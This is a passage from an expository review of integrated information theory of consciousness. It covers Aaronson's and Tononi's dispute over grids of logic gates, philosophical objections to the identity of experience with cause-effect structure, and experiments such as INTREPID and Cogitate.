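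To break the tie, Aaronson kept half the rows of the matrix and used each of them twice. This made the system less integrated but gave it a definite Φ of (n/2) log₂ p, half the information it could hold. Aaronson took this as a sign that the measure was fragile. IIT 4.0 now resolves ties by taking the largest loss among the tied cuts, but this does not answer Aaronson's main objection, that the Φ of such a system with about 10^14 variables would exceed any plausible value for the human brain. The system only evaluates a polynomial at a series of points, a calculation that DVD players use to correct errors.

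IIT has a good answer to the DVD player example, because Φ belongs to a physical circuit rather than to the function it computes. A stored-program computer could do the same calculation with a φs of zero. Aaronson anticipated this reply and turned to physical networks called *expander graphs*, in which each gate may connect to only three others, but every group of gates below a certain size connects to a larger group. To address the lack of feedback, he suggested repeatedly applying the operation to its own output. For IIT, that output would have to return to the same gates through physical connections. Aaronson was confident that someone could build such a circuit with a provably large Φ, but he did not work one out.

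### Tononi's blank wall

Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*. Aaronson published long extracts and a response in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large expander of exclusive-or gates would be conscious, and added that a flat square grid of them would be too.

Aaronson estimated that, on the early measure, Φ grows with the square root of the number of gates in a square grid but stays small in a line. Cutting a square grid of a million gates down the middle breaks about 1,000 links, while cutting a line breaks only one.

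The grid does not need to be active to have a cause-effect structure. If every gate is OFF and no input arrives, every gate stays OFF, but Tononi held that the causal relationships that make up space are there whether the elements are on or off. Albantakis and colleagues later wrote that a system stuck in one state is dynamically "dead" but may be phenomenally "alive".

Tononi's main positive argument was about empty space. Someone looking at a blank screen is immediately aware of countless places and how they are related, including which are to the left or right of others and which are close together. Tononi argued that some physical mechanism has to specify all these relationships, and that a grid does so through its causes and effects. Haun and Tononi later developed this idea into an account of why space feels extended.

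Aaronson objected that seeing a wall is not the same as being a wall. This is not quite fair, because Tononi was describing the mechanism behind the viewer's experience, not the wall. But Tononi's argument leaves a gap, because a grid on its own may have no experience even if a grid in the brain accounts for the spatial part of human experience. IIT's later account of time relies on this difference between an isolated grid and one within a larger system, because it requires the directed grid to belong to a larger complex.

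In his other reply, Aaronson pointed out that a person looking at a rope also sees places in order and at various distances, and asked why, under IIT, a grid of gates would have experience but a line of them would not. Haun and Tononi's account weakens this contrast, since their main model of felt space is a line of eight units.

Tononi and Aaronson also disagreed about whether to judge the theory by common sense. Tononi pointed out that people once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. He wanted to judge the theory by facts about the brain, such as that removing the cerebellum, whose modules lack lateral connections, hardly affects consciousness. Aaronson replied that clear cases determine what a word means, and that a new thermometer showing boiling water to be colder than ice would be wrong. He also found it inconsistent to count an unconscious cerebellum in IIT's favour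 while refusing to count an apparently unconscious grid against it.

A reader who commented on the post partly defended Tononi by arguing that people without a cerebellum can describe their experience, which is evidence that it contributes little to *their* consciousness. Aaronson correctly answered that this leaves open whether the cerebellum has a separate consciousness of its own. Experiments on people can test whether IIT picks out the right parts of a person's brain, but nobody can ask a grid of gates what it experiences. Tononi's verdict on the grid is therefore only as reliable as the inference from human brains to very different systems.

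Another reader noticed that, under IIT, a large grid would be conscious but an ordinary computer simulating it would not. Aaronson agreed and added that any high-Φ system could have a low-Φ counterpart that behaves the same way.

### What the exclusive-or ring adds

In 2014, neither side had a proof about a particular circuit under the theory's full set of rules. Mayeux's theorem now provides one for rings of exclusive-or units under the 2023 definitions. Its bound on Φ also applies when every unit is ON. In that state each unit has three ON inputs, an odd number, so every unit stays ON and the hardware is idle.

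The theorem also means that the objection no longer needs Tononi's large square grid, because a few dozen gates in a ring are enough. Cutting the ring into two arcs affects only four units, however long the ring is, so φs stays small, much as Aaronson expected for a line. But IIT 4.0 measures the quantity of consciousness by Φ, not φs, and the overlaps among a one-dimensional ring's distinctions are enough to make Φ enormous.

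The ring also weakens Tononi and Koch's reason for expecting computers to break up. They pointed to the small number of connections per gate, but each unit in the ring takes input from only itself and two others. The explanation for the 117-unit computer must instead be its one-way influences and bottlenecks.

Real chips contain somewhat similar loops. Engineers use *linear-feedback shift registers*, loops of memory cells with a few exclusive-or gates, to generate bits that look random. Most of the cells copy the previous cell, so the structure of these loops is probably closer to that of the copy loop, which has few relations, than to that of Mayeux's ring.

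The 2026 definition of φs gives zero to any grid or ring of perfect gates, but real gates sometimes make errors, so the definition may not solve the problem for real hardware. If each of 40 units makes an error once in a thousand steps, the new limit on the ring's φs is −40 × log₂ 0.999, or about 0.058 ibits. The limit is lower for any smaller set of units, so the whole ring would probably still be the complex. Mayeux's proof does not cover noisy units, and nobody has calculated how much of the ring's Φ would remain. If most of it did, defenders of IIT would still have to answer as Tononi did in 2014, by accepting that such a device is conscious.

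## Is an experience identical to its cause-effect structure?

According to IIT, an experience is identical to a Φ-structure. Proponents call this claim the *explanatory identity*. It implies that anything with the right structure has the experience, however unlikely the hardware, which is why Tononi could accept that a grid of idle gates is conscious.

### What the identity claims

According to Tononi and Boly, the cause-effect structure of a complex in its current state should account for every property of the experience, with nothing added. The theory identifies the whole experience that someone has at a given moment with this Φ-structure, not with the neurons or their activity. Tononi and Boly describe the neurons as a folded-up summary of what exists, which researchers unfold by working out every distinction and relation.

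Barrett and colleagues add that the cause-effect structure differs from the physical interactions between a system's parts. For example, the connections in the one-way loop of six units form a closed ring, but its Φ-structure consists of three separate pieces.

The identity is one-to-one, so every distinction and relation in the experience has a counterpart in the Φ-structure, and vice versa. If the six-unit lattice is conscious, its experience therefore contains 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations. Grasso and colleagues conclude that changing any one of these should change the experience in a specific way.

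Tononi and Boly hold that an experience and its Φ-structure are one thing, which exists for itself as an experience and which an outside observer can describe as causes and effects. This is a stronger claim than a correlation. A correlation between a brain signal and waking up allows for exceptions, whereas a single Φ-structure without an experience would refute the identity. The claim also differs from saying that the brain causes experience, because a cause and its effect are two things, or that experience emerges from complex activity, because in IIT the structure does not produce anything further.

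If two brains had Φ-structures of the same form, there would still be two experiences, but they would feel exactly alike. The theory therefore needs a way to tell when two structures have the same form.

### When two structures have the same form

In the earlier example of a complex with units A to D and two distinctions, renaming the units W to Z doesn't change any φd or φr value, because the formulas use only probabilities and numbers of units. Two Φ-structures have the same form if their units can be paired so that every distinction in one has a partner in the other with the same φd and with a cause and effect over the corresponding units. The relations then match automatically.

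Tononi and Boly hold that a substrate's causal power is its transition probability matrix, with no need for properties such as mass or charge. If four neurons and four transistors had the same matrix and were in matching states, their cause-effect structures would have the same form despite the difference in material.

Swapping ON and OFF might mean swapping only the names, so that "ON" now refers to a silent neuron. This changes nothing, because the calculation only checks whether two distinctions specify the same state for the same unit. It never compares the states of different units, so swapping the names for a single unit would also change nothing.

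Physically switching every unit to its opposite state is different. Suppose that B turns ON only when A and C are both ON:

| Present state of A and C | Effect of A alone on B | Effect of the pair on B |
|---|---|---|
| both ON | 0.5 ibits | 2 ibits |
| both OFF | 0.415 ibits | none |

When A and C are both OFF, either one is enough to keep B OFF, so the pair adds nothing. To restore the original structure, an engineer would also have to change the rule so that B turns ON when *either* A or C is ON.

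Some rules treat ON and OFF alike, and under those rules the physical switch makes no difference. In the pair of units that copy each other, all-ON and all-OFF have cause-effect structures of the same form. The same is true of all 128 states of the simulated grid for time, as long as each unit's state matches its input, which is why silence would flow just as a melody does.

Swapping causes and effects throughout a structure, however, cannot count as mere renaming. If it did, nothing would distinguish the "now" end of a directed grid from the "then" end, and the account of felt time would not explain why time feels directed.

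These rules determine only whether two structures are the same. Tononi and Boly also expect similar experiences to have similar Φ-structures, but IIT 4.0 has no measure of how similar two structures are. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*

### A map from systems to experiences

Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, express the theory as a mathematical map from a system S in a state s to the system's experience, E(S, s). Each system has an *experience space*, the set of experiences it could have. Every experience in the set has an intensity, and any two have a distance between them. Multiplying an experience by a number multiplies its intensity by that number.

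Kleiner and Tull based the map on IIT 3.0, so it has concepts but no relations. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each group of units, find the most integrated cause and effect, and give both the intensity of the less integrated one.
2. Collect the results for all groups into a single shape.
3. Cut the system in every permitted way and measure how far the shape moves. The smallest distance is the system's integration.
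4. Repeat this for every subsystem. The one with the highest integration is conscious, and that value, Φ, becomes the intensity of its experience.

Dividing the experience by its intensity then leaves its quality. IIT 4.0 has no corresponding step. In the example with two distinctions, doubling both φd values would double every φr and raise Φ from 2.5 to 5 ibits. Kleiner and Tull would say a doubled experience has the same quality and twice the quantity. In IIT 4.0 the φ values are part of the structure, so it is less clear whether the two experiences would differ only in quantity.

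The map's distances compare only experiences that one system could have, because each system has its own experience space. Comparing two people's experiences would require a further rule for matching their spaces.

### Identity or correspondence?

E(S, s) could *be* an experience or only describe one, and the map is compatible with both. *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions a weaker formulation of IIT, in which the Φ-structure corresponds to the properties of an experience without being identical to the experience. Structure and experience could then be two different things that always correspond because of a law of nature.

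No experiment could show whether an experience is identical to its cause-effect structure or only corresponds exactly to it, because both views predict the same experience for every structure. The identity view is simpler. On the correspondence view, someone would still have to explain why the law linking structures to experiences holds, or accept it as a basic fact.

Barrett and colleagues describe a more cautious position called *weak IIT*. Strong IIT identifies experience with the theory's quantities in every physical system. Under weak IIT, researchers only look for measurements that help explain consciousness in particular situations, such as the difference between waking and anaesthesia. The perturbational complexity index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, which supports weak and strong IIT equally. Someone who accepts only weak IIT does not have to believe that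 a ring of 40 exclusive-or units is conscious, but they also cannot use the theory to decide whether an unfamiliar machine is conscious.

### The case for the identity

In the 1950s, some philosophers argued that sensations are identical to brain processes. Critics called this a *brute* identity, because nothing about the brain process explained why it went with one sensation rather than another. Hendren and colleagues argue that IIT avoids this problem because it starts from the experience and looks for causes and effects with the same structure. In IIT's account of space, one spot containing another corresponds to one distinction including another. This match gives a reason to pair a grid with felt space rather than with pain.

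Hendren and colleagues add that one such match would not be very convincing. The argument gets stronger as the same principles account for more kinds of content. Grasso and colleagues list seven criteria for judging whether IIT gives a good explanation, and compare each to what chemistry has achieved:

| Criterion | What a good explanation does | Where IIT stands |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | covers a wide range of cases | models of space and time, a partial account of objects, a sketch for colour |
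| Synthesis | brings different cases under common principles | every content consists of distinctions and relations |
| Specificity | accounts for particular details | definitions of size, boundary and duration, but no account of depth |
| Self-consistency | uses its terms in the same way throughout | inclusion, connection and fusion carry over from space to time, but have no precise version for objects |
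| System consistency | fits the rest of science | links contents to known types of brain wiring, but does not yet fit fundamental physics |
| Simplicity | needs few principles | five properties of experience, plus several further assumptions |
| Scientific validation | makes predictions that could fail | predicts that a change in structure alters experience even if activity stays the same |

IIT's greatest strength is its account of why space feels extended and time seems to flow, since its rivals have nothing comparable. But Barrett and colleagues point out that fundamental physics describes the world with continuous fields, while IIT needs separate units that update in steps. They think IIT would have to be reformulated to be consistent with physics.

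IIT is also less simple than Grasso and colleagues suggest. They write that the whole account follows from five properties of experience, but Tononi and Boly list further assumptions, including that a real world exists beyond experience, that the universe has a finite number of smallest units, and that nothing exists more than the least it exists. The last of these affects every value of φ.

Meeting the criteria would still not establish an identity. An exact correspondence between Φ-structures and experiences would do equally well on most of them.

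### Does structure leave the feeling out?

Some objections apply to every theory that explains experience by structure. The best known comes from what the philosopher David Chalmers called the *hard problem* of explaining why any physical state is conscious at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, scientists usually explain what a thing does, how it changes and how it is put together. Someone could know all this about a conscious mind and still ask why it is conscious. A Φ-structure describes how something is put together, so it seems to leave the same question open.

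Hendren and colleagues reply that the objection assumes a division between structure and quality. Bertrand Russell held that physics describes how things relate to one another but not what they are in themselves, and some philosophers have since proposed that consciousness is this missing inner quality. Hendren and colleagues reject the division and hold that "all quality is structure". In their view, an experience has a structure for the person who has it before anyone describes it from outside.

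The claim that an experience is identical to its cause-effect structure is most convincing for space. It is hard to see what would be left of the sky's extent if it had no parts that contain or adjoin one another. But the fact that every experience has a structure does not show that it has nothing else. Redness is the difficult case, and Hendren and colleagues accept that IIT still has to show that redness has an internal structure. Until then, the claim that all quality is structure is a hypothesis that fits some qualities well.

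### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a different problem, in response to Russell. Any collection with the right number of members can have any structure. For example, someone can arrange a smell, an itch and a sound in a row by writing down the pairs "smell, itch" and "itch, sound" and calling the members of each pair neighbours. Saying that an experience contains three things in a row would then mean only that it contains three things.

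In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that IIT faces the Newman problem because its calculation produces a mathematical structure but no translation of that structure into what it feels like. Chalmers calls the lack of a translation IIT's "Rosetta Stone problem". Researchers can get around it with people by pointing to the experience they mean, such as seeing the sky spread out, but not with an animal or a machine that shares no language with them.

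Newman's objection does not apply to the relations in a Φ-structure. Nobody can create one of these relations by writing down a list of pairs, because they depend on which units the causes and effects share, and an experimenter can test that. The difficulty is with the structure of experience. Hendren and colleagues answer that each quality is what it is because of its own internal structure as well as its relations to other qualities. But if that internal structure also consists of parts and relations, Newman's objection applies to those parts too.

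Kleiner and Tim Ludwig propose a better solution in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023). They require each relation to correspond to something in the experience that changes exactly when the relation is broken. Two spots on a wall meet this requirement, because moving one changes how their arrangement looks. The smell, the itch and the sound do not, because they have no felt order that could change.

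IIT could adopt this definition, and its account of space nearly does so already, since people can see that one spot contains another. The claim about space therefore has content. For redness, or for a grid of gates outside any brain, nobody can yet say which felt feature corresponds to a given relation.

### Seeing a tiger and dreaming of one

Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, object to any theory on which experience depends only on what is inside the brain. Someone who meets a tiger can see its details, while a dreamed tiger may have far fewer. They think perception is more informative than dreaming because it connects a person with their surroundings. In IIT, the surroundings are not part of the Φ-structure, so Lopez and Montemayor doubt the theory can explain the difference.

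The objection combines two differences between dreaming of a tiger and seeing one, in detail and in accuracy. If the dreamed tiger has less detail, its Φ-structure can differ too, which is consistent with IIT. If a dream had exactly the same detail but was false, IIT would imply that it felt exactly like seeing a tiger. This is plausible, because how an experience feels is a separate question from whether it is accurate. Lopez and Montemayor have a stronger point about attention, because IIT has only begun to explain how attention shapes an experience.

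### Which structure goes with which quality?

In *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, the philosopher Pautz (2019) argues that IIT's proponents have not yet put forward a theory clear enough to be true or false. Pautz also questions the theory's explanation of qualitative content and the idea that consciousness comes in amounts.

Any structural theory needs rules that connect structures with qualities. IIT is more open to challenge on this point than most, because it assigns an experience to every complex, however small. The pair of units that copy each other has two distinctions, each with its cause and effect over the same unit. In the account of space, a distinction with this feature corresponds to a spot. But neither distinction includes the other, so by that account each should feel both like a point and like the whole field.

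A defender could reasonably reply that these descriptions apply only to spots within a space, and that the pair has no space. But this leaves open what the pair's experience *is* like. Researchers can use IIT to calculate the pair's structure completely, but no one can translate the result into a description of the experience. IIT researchers have proposed translations for a few patterns and expect to find more, so answering Pautz's question about content depends partly on work they have not finished.

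The question about amounts is harder to answer because Φ does not measure variety. Hendren and colleagues acknowledge that an experience of pure space could have the same Φ as one full of colours, sounds and objects. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing the single number with several, to describe a state of consciousness along more than one dimension.

### More detail than anyone can notice

Tononi and Boly call the number of distinctions and relations in a large complex "hyper-astronomical". If the one-to-one identity holds, every one of them is part of how the experience feels, yet nobody looking at a blank wall notices nearly that many components. A less detailed structural theory would not have this problem.

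Tononi and Boly reply that experience is that rich, even in darkness and silence, and that introspection is too coarse to reveal it. They see this as an advantage, because Φ-structures could let researchers analyse an experience much more finely than the person having it can. Scientists have often found detail that nobody could see, such as the vast number of molecules in a glass of water that looks smooth.

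The comparison with water has a weakness, because the molecules explain how water looks but are not part of its look. IIT makes the stronger claim that each distinction and relation is itself part of the feeling. In the six-unit lattice, the average relation accounts for less than a millionth of Φ. If one such relation disappeared, a person with a similar structure would presumably notice nothing, but IIT would still imply that their experience had changed.

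Introspection is equally compatible with a looser match, in which an experience depends only on the larger features of the Φ-structure and many slightly different structures feel exactly the same. It can support the claim that felt space has overlapping parts, but not the claim that the match extends to every relation. That claim rests on the simplicity of a complete identity.

### Does the description fit because the theory shaped it?

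IIT begins with introspection, so a mistake there would affect everything that follows. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, object that a few theorists arrived at the basic properties by examining their own experience, without a validated method. They recommend interviewing hundreds of people, using techniques that help them describe their experience in detail, and then looking for what the descriptions have in common. Such interviews might reveal aspects of spatial experience that IIT has missed. Researchers in the tradition of Edmund Husserl, for example, include the body and self-awareness among the structures common to every experience.

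Proponents test whether a property is basic by trying to conceive of an experience without it and seeing whether the attempt fails. For example, someone who tries to imagine an experience that is not unified ends up imagining two experiences, each unified.

Hendren and colleagues have no comparable test for particular contents. They recommend setting aside everything except the content in question, then asking what its building blocks are and how they combine, but they admit that this is hard to make systematic. The question also assumes that the content has building blocks, as a theory of distinctions and relations requires. Someone who found that felt space had no parts until they paid attention to it could not give that answer.

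Circularity is a real but limited danger. The theory can influence how its proponents describe felt space, but it cannot guarantee that a network will match their description, and the scrambled network did not. Independent interviews would help most with reflexivity, the hardest property to find by introspection, particularly if the interviewers did not know what IIT predicts.

### Which side explains the other?

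Signorelli and colleagues also find a tension in the claim that an experience is identical to its cause-effect structure. IIT's proponents hold that experience is what exists most fundamentally, and that physical existence is only what a conscious observer can establish by observing and manipulating things. Yet they use the physical description to explain the experience.

In most scientific identities, the side that explains the other is also the more fundamental. Chemists explain the properties of water by its H₂O molecules, and the discovery changed people's idea of what water is. In IIT, the Φ-structure explains the experience, but the experience is supposed to be more fundamental. Signorelli and colleagues compare this to a flagpole and its shadow, where the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. Grasso and colleagues favour a comparison with chemistry, which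 makes the tension more visible because atoms are more fundamental than the compounds they explain.

Tononi and Boly say the identity explains one sense of existence in terms of another that an outside observer can investigate. A defender could add that consciousness is a special case because no other scientific identity has a first-person side. Signorelli and colleagues consider this reply but point out that IIT's proponents still model their identity on ordinary scientific identities.

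They suggest that IIT could either reverse the explanation, using the structure of felt space to explain why the brain contains grids, or stop claiming that experience is fundamental. The second option would leave every calculation and prediction unchanged, so this objection threatens IIT's view of what exists more than its account of what experiences are like.

The claim of identity raises another difficulty. If an experience is a structure of causes and effects, every experience has causal power. But IIT does not include causal power among the properties that introspection finds in every experience, because someone could experience a plain red canvas without experiencing causation. Signorelli and colleagues think proponents need to say whether the experience and the structure are the same thing or the structure is only a way of making sense of the experience. They read earlier versions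 of IIT as making the first claim and the current version as making mainly the second.

Proponents of IIT could still hold that an experience is literally identical to its cause-effect structure by saying that the experience has causal power without seeming to, just as water consists of molecules without looking as if it does. They would then have to accept that introspection can miss something true of every experience, even though IIT relies on introspection to find the properties that every experience has.

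## Can experiments link cause-effect structure to what is felt?

Integrated information theory differs most clearly from its rivals in predicting that changing a Φ-structure should alter what someone feels, even if neural activity and behaviour stay comparable. Grasso and colleagues accept that failing to find such a change would count against the theory.

Taken literally, the prediction is impossible to test, because researchers learn what people feel from behaviour, such as a spoken answer or a button press. Experimenters instead have to keep the activity and the task as similar as possible and look for differences in what people report. Nobody can work out the Φ-structure of a brain, so they also have to change something that should affect it, such as the connections between neurons, and infer from the theory how the structure would change.

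### Making two points look closer together

IIT's account of space depends on lateral connections, which link neurons that respond to neighbouring places in the visual field. Song, Haun and Tononi (2017), in *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, tried to strengthen some of these connections in 30 people. Neurons that repeatedly fire together tend to become more strongly connected, so they flashed two dots at the same moment, one above the other, on the right side of the visual field while each participant looked straight ahead. The pair flashed 275 times in two minutes.

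Before and after this training, participants compared the distance between two dots on the trained side with the distance between two dots on the left. A computer adjusted the left pair until the distances looked equal. After training with dots 4.4 degrees apart, the distance between the trained points looked 3.5 percent shorter. The effect fell to 1.1 percent when the training dots were 1.2 degrees closer together or farther apart.

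Song and colleagues also give a figure of 7.2 percent, obtained by aligning the data at the separation that produced the largest effect in each participant. That separation probably varies from person to person, because visual cortex differs in size. But choosing each person's peak after seeing the data also tends to select measurements inflated by chance, so 3.5 percent is the safer estimate.

Training also affected points that had never flashed. Pairs of dots 0.4 and 0.8 degrees farther apart than the training dots looked 4.2 and 3.6 percent closer together. Song and colleagues argue that a change in the signals arriving from the eye could not explain this, and that neither that change nor a shift of attention would make the effect peak at a middle distance. Lateral connections could explain both results. The effect would be weaker for dots so close together that they activate overlapping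 groups of neurons, or so far apart that the neurons they activate have no direct links.

However, the experiment did not measure any neurons, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out changes in incoming connections or in attention. The main experiment also had no condition in which the two dots flashed at different times. Such a condition would have given each location the same stimulation without linking the two.

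Even if the lateral connections did change, ordinary plasticity could explain the result. Stronger connections would alter how neurons respond to the test dots, and any theory in which those responses help people judge distance would allow for a shift in their judgements. The experiment supports a role for lateral connections in felt distance, but it does not separate the effect of a change in structure from that of a change in activity.

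Song and colleagues reasoned that a stronger connection makes two spots more closely related, and so makes them look nearer, but they did not calculate a cause-effect structure. In Haun and Tononi's later account, the distance between two spots depends on the smallest spot that contains both, and it is not obvious that a stronger connection would make that spot smaller.

### Is there less space around a hole in the map?

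More direct tests are under way in INTREPID, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which supporters of competing theories agree on experiments and predictions in advance. The project compares IIT with two theories based on *predictive processing*, the view that perception depends on an internal model of the world, which the brain corrects using incoming signals. Active inference emphasises actions that reduce uncertainty, such as eye movements and shifts of attention, while neurorepresentationalism emphasises how the brain combines signals from different senses and levels of the cortex.

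One experiment uses the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The matching patch of visual cortex receives input only from the other eye. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) use coloured glasses to show dots to one eye at a time. Participants compare a distance that spans the blind spot with one that does not. In two other tasks, they judge the size of a circle around the blind spot and the curve of a dot's path beside it. The researchers plan to test 32 participants per task.

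Less visual cortex corresponds to the blind spot, so IIT's proponents predict that people will experience less space there and that distances across it will look shorter. They did not specify how much shorter, and supporters of neurorepresentationalism predict either no change or a slight shrinkage, so a small effect would fit both theories. Earlier experiments found little or no distortion across the blind spot, which is unpromising for IIT. Abbatecola and colleagues try to improve on these experiments by keeping the stimuli away from the blind spot's edge, where the visual system tends to fill in what is missing.

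Another experiment studies people with a *cortical scotoma*, a blind area caused by damage to the visual cortex. Haun, Monai and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, plan to recruit 24 patients each in Madison and Boston, and a similar number of people without a scotoma. Patients will compare the distance between dots on either side of the blind area with the distance between dots in the intact part of their vision. If dots 10 degrees apart across the scotoma look as far apart as dots 9 degrees apart elsewhere, felt space has contracted by 10 percent.

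According to IIT, damage that causes a blind area removes distinctions and relations, so the space around that area should close up. Patients whose blind area is surrounded by intact vision are the most informative, because losing the middle of the visual field changes its overall shape more than losing a corner. An earlier study of two patients provides a little evidence of this effect. Objects spanning the blind area looked compressed to them, which the researchers called the "thin man" phenomenon.

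Haun and colleagues will classify each patient separately. Contraction in most patients would favour IIT, no contraction in most would favour active inference, and a mixture would favour neurorepresentationalism. A mixture would be hard to interpret because the patients' injuries differ so much that IIT's supporters could also expect a mixture. Contraction would also have rival explanations, since damage removes activity along with connections, and the surviving cortex may reorganise in ways that bias judgements of distance.

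| INTREPID experiment | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural blind spot | space shrinks | no change or slight shrinkage | no shrinkage, but less precise judgements | protocol only, January 2026 |
| Cortical scotoma | space shrinks | no change or slight shrinkage | no change | data collection well advanced, no results, November 2026 |
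| Silent neurons in mice | half of visual space is lost | loss only if the neurons' background activity affects other areas | no loss, but possible changes in speed or accuracy | data collection at an early stage, February 2025 |

A fourth INTREPID experiment mainly tests active inference. Its protocol, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, warns that when an experiment is built around one theory, supporters of other theories may need extra assumptions to make any prediction, and may have little confidence in it.

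### Silent neurons and disabled ones

The mouse experiment comes closest to changing structure without changing activity. In the five-unit simulation described earlier, locking a silent unit OFF lowered Φ even though every unit stayed in the same state. *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to do something similar in the visual cortex. The researchers would use *optogenetics* to make neurons sensitive to light, so that shining a light on them stops them from firing.

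A mouse sees two striped patches, one on each side, and has to lick a spout on the left or right depending on where the midpoint between the patches lies. The left visual cortex handles the right side of the visual field, and in some trials a light disables the part of it that is not responding to either patch. IIT's proponents predict that the mouse will lose felt space on the right, even though the neurons responding to the right-hand patch still work.

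Suppose the left patch is far to the left of center and the right patch is even farther to the right. The midpoint between them is then on the right, so a mouse that sees both patches should lick right. A mouse with only the left half of its visual space would see just one patch, near the left end of the remaining space, so it should lick left.

The researchers vary how active the disabled neurons would otherwise have been. With a grey background, their average firing rate in pilot recordings could not be distinguished from zero. With a black background they fired a little, and with a pattern of visual noise they fired more. Disabling the visual cortex reduced activity in a connected frontal area only with the noise pattern. Supporters of neurorepresentationalism therefore predict a loss of space only in that condition, while IIT's proponents predict it in all three. (Grasso and colleagues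 describe IIT's prediction the other way round, but the protocol, which Tononi co-wrote, is explicit.)

The prediction for silent neurons faces a difficulty, because a mouse can lick differently only if the neurons controlling its tongue fire differently. Disabling a neuron that is already silent does not change the signals it sends, so it cannot change what other neurons do next. The same follows from IIT's own transition probability matrix, where the next state of the other units depends on the present state, which is the same whether or not the silent neuron is disabled. Disabling the neuron affects the others only once it would otherwise have fired.

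If the mice change their answers, some of the neurons that were disabled would probably have fired during the trial if left alone. An average rate close to zero still allows occasional spikes in a large population. The result would surprise supporters of neurorepresentationalism, who expect such weak activity not to matter, but they could still attribute it to the missing spikes. If the mice do not change their answers, IIT's proponents could say that the experience changed without affecting behaviour, but they would then be giving up the prediction they registered.

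### A quiet cortex in meditation

IIT claims that a silent but working cortex could support a rich experience. A possible example is *pure presence*, a state in which experienced meditators report a vast, clear awareness without thoughts, objects or a sense of self. In *Neural correlates of pure presence* (2024), Boly and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of long-term meditators. Fast gamma activity, which usually accompanies neural firing, was lower during pure presence than during mind-wandering.

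Grasso and colleagues suggest that their reasoning about silent neurons may also explain the pure extendedness that people report in deep meditation. The study is consistent with this, and it weakens the claim that a vivid experience needs a lot of cortical activity.

But neurons can still fire when gamma activity is lower, and scalp electrodes cannot show whether particular neurons are firing. A supporter of predictive processing could say that the remaining activity maintains a simple internal model with very little in it. Comparing a quiet cortex with a disabled one would separate the theories, but the study did not do this. The meditators also described the state from memory, perhaps in the vocabulary of their traditions.

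### Stretching the present

The account of time leads to similar predictions, which Grasso and colleagues summarise from *Why does time feel the way it does?*:

- The length of the experienced present should depend on the number of units in the directed grid.
- The length of the shortest moment should depend on how long the units take to update.
- Activating units nearer one end of the grid should make a stimulus seem more recent, and activating units nearer the other end should make it seem further in the past.
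- Changing the connections should make time seem to pass faster or slower even if activity stays the same.

Grasso and colleagues cite no experiment that has tested these predictions. The last is the most distinctive, and they suggest it may explain why time seems to change speed during strong emotion or in altered states. However, emotion also changes attention, arousal and how much people remember, any of which could affect how long an event seems to last. To test the prediction, researchers would need to find a directed grid in the brain and change its lateral connections while checking that its activity stayed the same. A longer grid is also hard to distinguish from a longer-lasting memory of the sounds, since a listener might give the same report for both.

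### Integrated information in sleeping animals

Studies of sleep come closer to calculating Φ from real neurons. In *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, Onoda (2026) tested whether Φ falls in non-REM sleep, when people report fewer dreams than in REM sleep. The study used existing recordings from the visual cortex of 19 mice and the frontal cortex of 11 rats.

Onoda sorted the neurons recorded in the mice into four groups by cortical layer. A group counted as ON if any of its neurons fired within a short time window. The four groups together had 16 possible states, and Onoda built a transition probability matrix by counting how often each state followed another. Onoda then used PyPhi to calculate Φ for each state under IIT 4.0, and averaged the results separately for waking, non-REM sleep and REM sleep.

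In the visual cortex, Φ was highest with windows of about 50 milliseconds, and at that scale it was lower in non-REM sleep than in waking. It dropped most during pauses of about 175 milliseconds in which almost all the neurons fell silent together. In the frontal cortex, with windows of 240 to 280 milliseconds, Φ was lower in non-REM sleep than in REM sleep and, less clearly, than in waking. But with windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, it was higher in non-REM sleep than in either.

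Neurons also fired less in non-REM sleep, which could lower Φ by itself. To check this, Onoda randomly removed spikes until the firing rates matched. In the frontal cortex, Φ was still lower in non-REM sleep than in waking, although the difference was weak. In the visual cortex, the difference between waking and non-REM sleep disappeared, while Φ was lower in REM sleep than in waking. This last result does not fit easily with IIT, because REM sleep often comes with vivid visual dreams.

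The calculation also departs from the theory's definition, because Onoda observed which states followed one another instead of setting the neurons' states. If another brain area drives all four groups, they can seem to influence one another when they do not. No one has identified the four groups as a complex in the animal's brain, either. The values are therefore the Φ of a small statistical model based on the recordings.

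At best, the study bears on the *quantity* of consciousness, because it reduces each structure to a single number. In the mice, Φ also fell in non-REM sleep when Onoda assigned the neurons to the four groups at random. The drop therefore did not depend on a particular arrangement of the neurons, which IIT's explanation of what space feels like requires. The animals also could not report their experiences, so there was no description to compare with a structure.

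### What the Cogitate experiment tested

The best-known test of IIT in people looked at where and when the brain is active. The Cogitate Consortium, another adversarial collaboration, ran the test and reported it in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). It compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when a network that includes the front of the brain makes it widely available. While 256 participants looked at clearly visible images, researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

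IIT's proponents predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as an image was on the screen, and the researchers found such activity. The proponents also predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised with areas that respond to faces or objects, from 0.3 seconds after an image appeared until it disappeared, but the researchers found only early, brief synchrony. The workspace theory's prediction about synchrony failed too, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, adds that the burst of frontal activity that the theory's proponents expected when an image disappeared was also missing.

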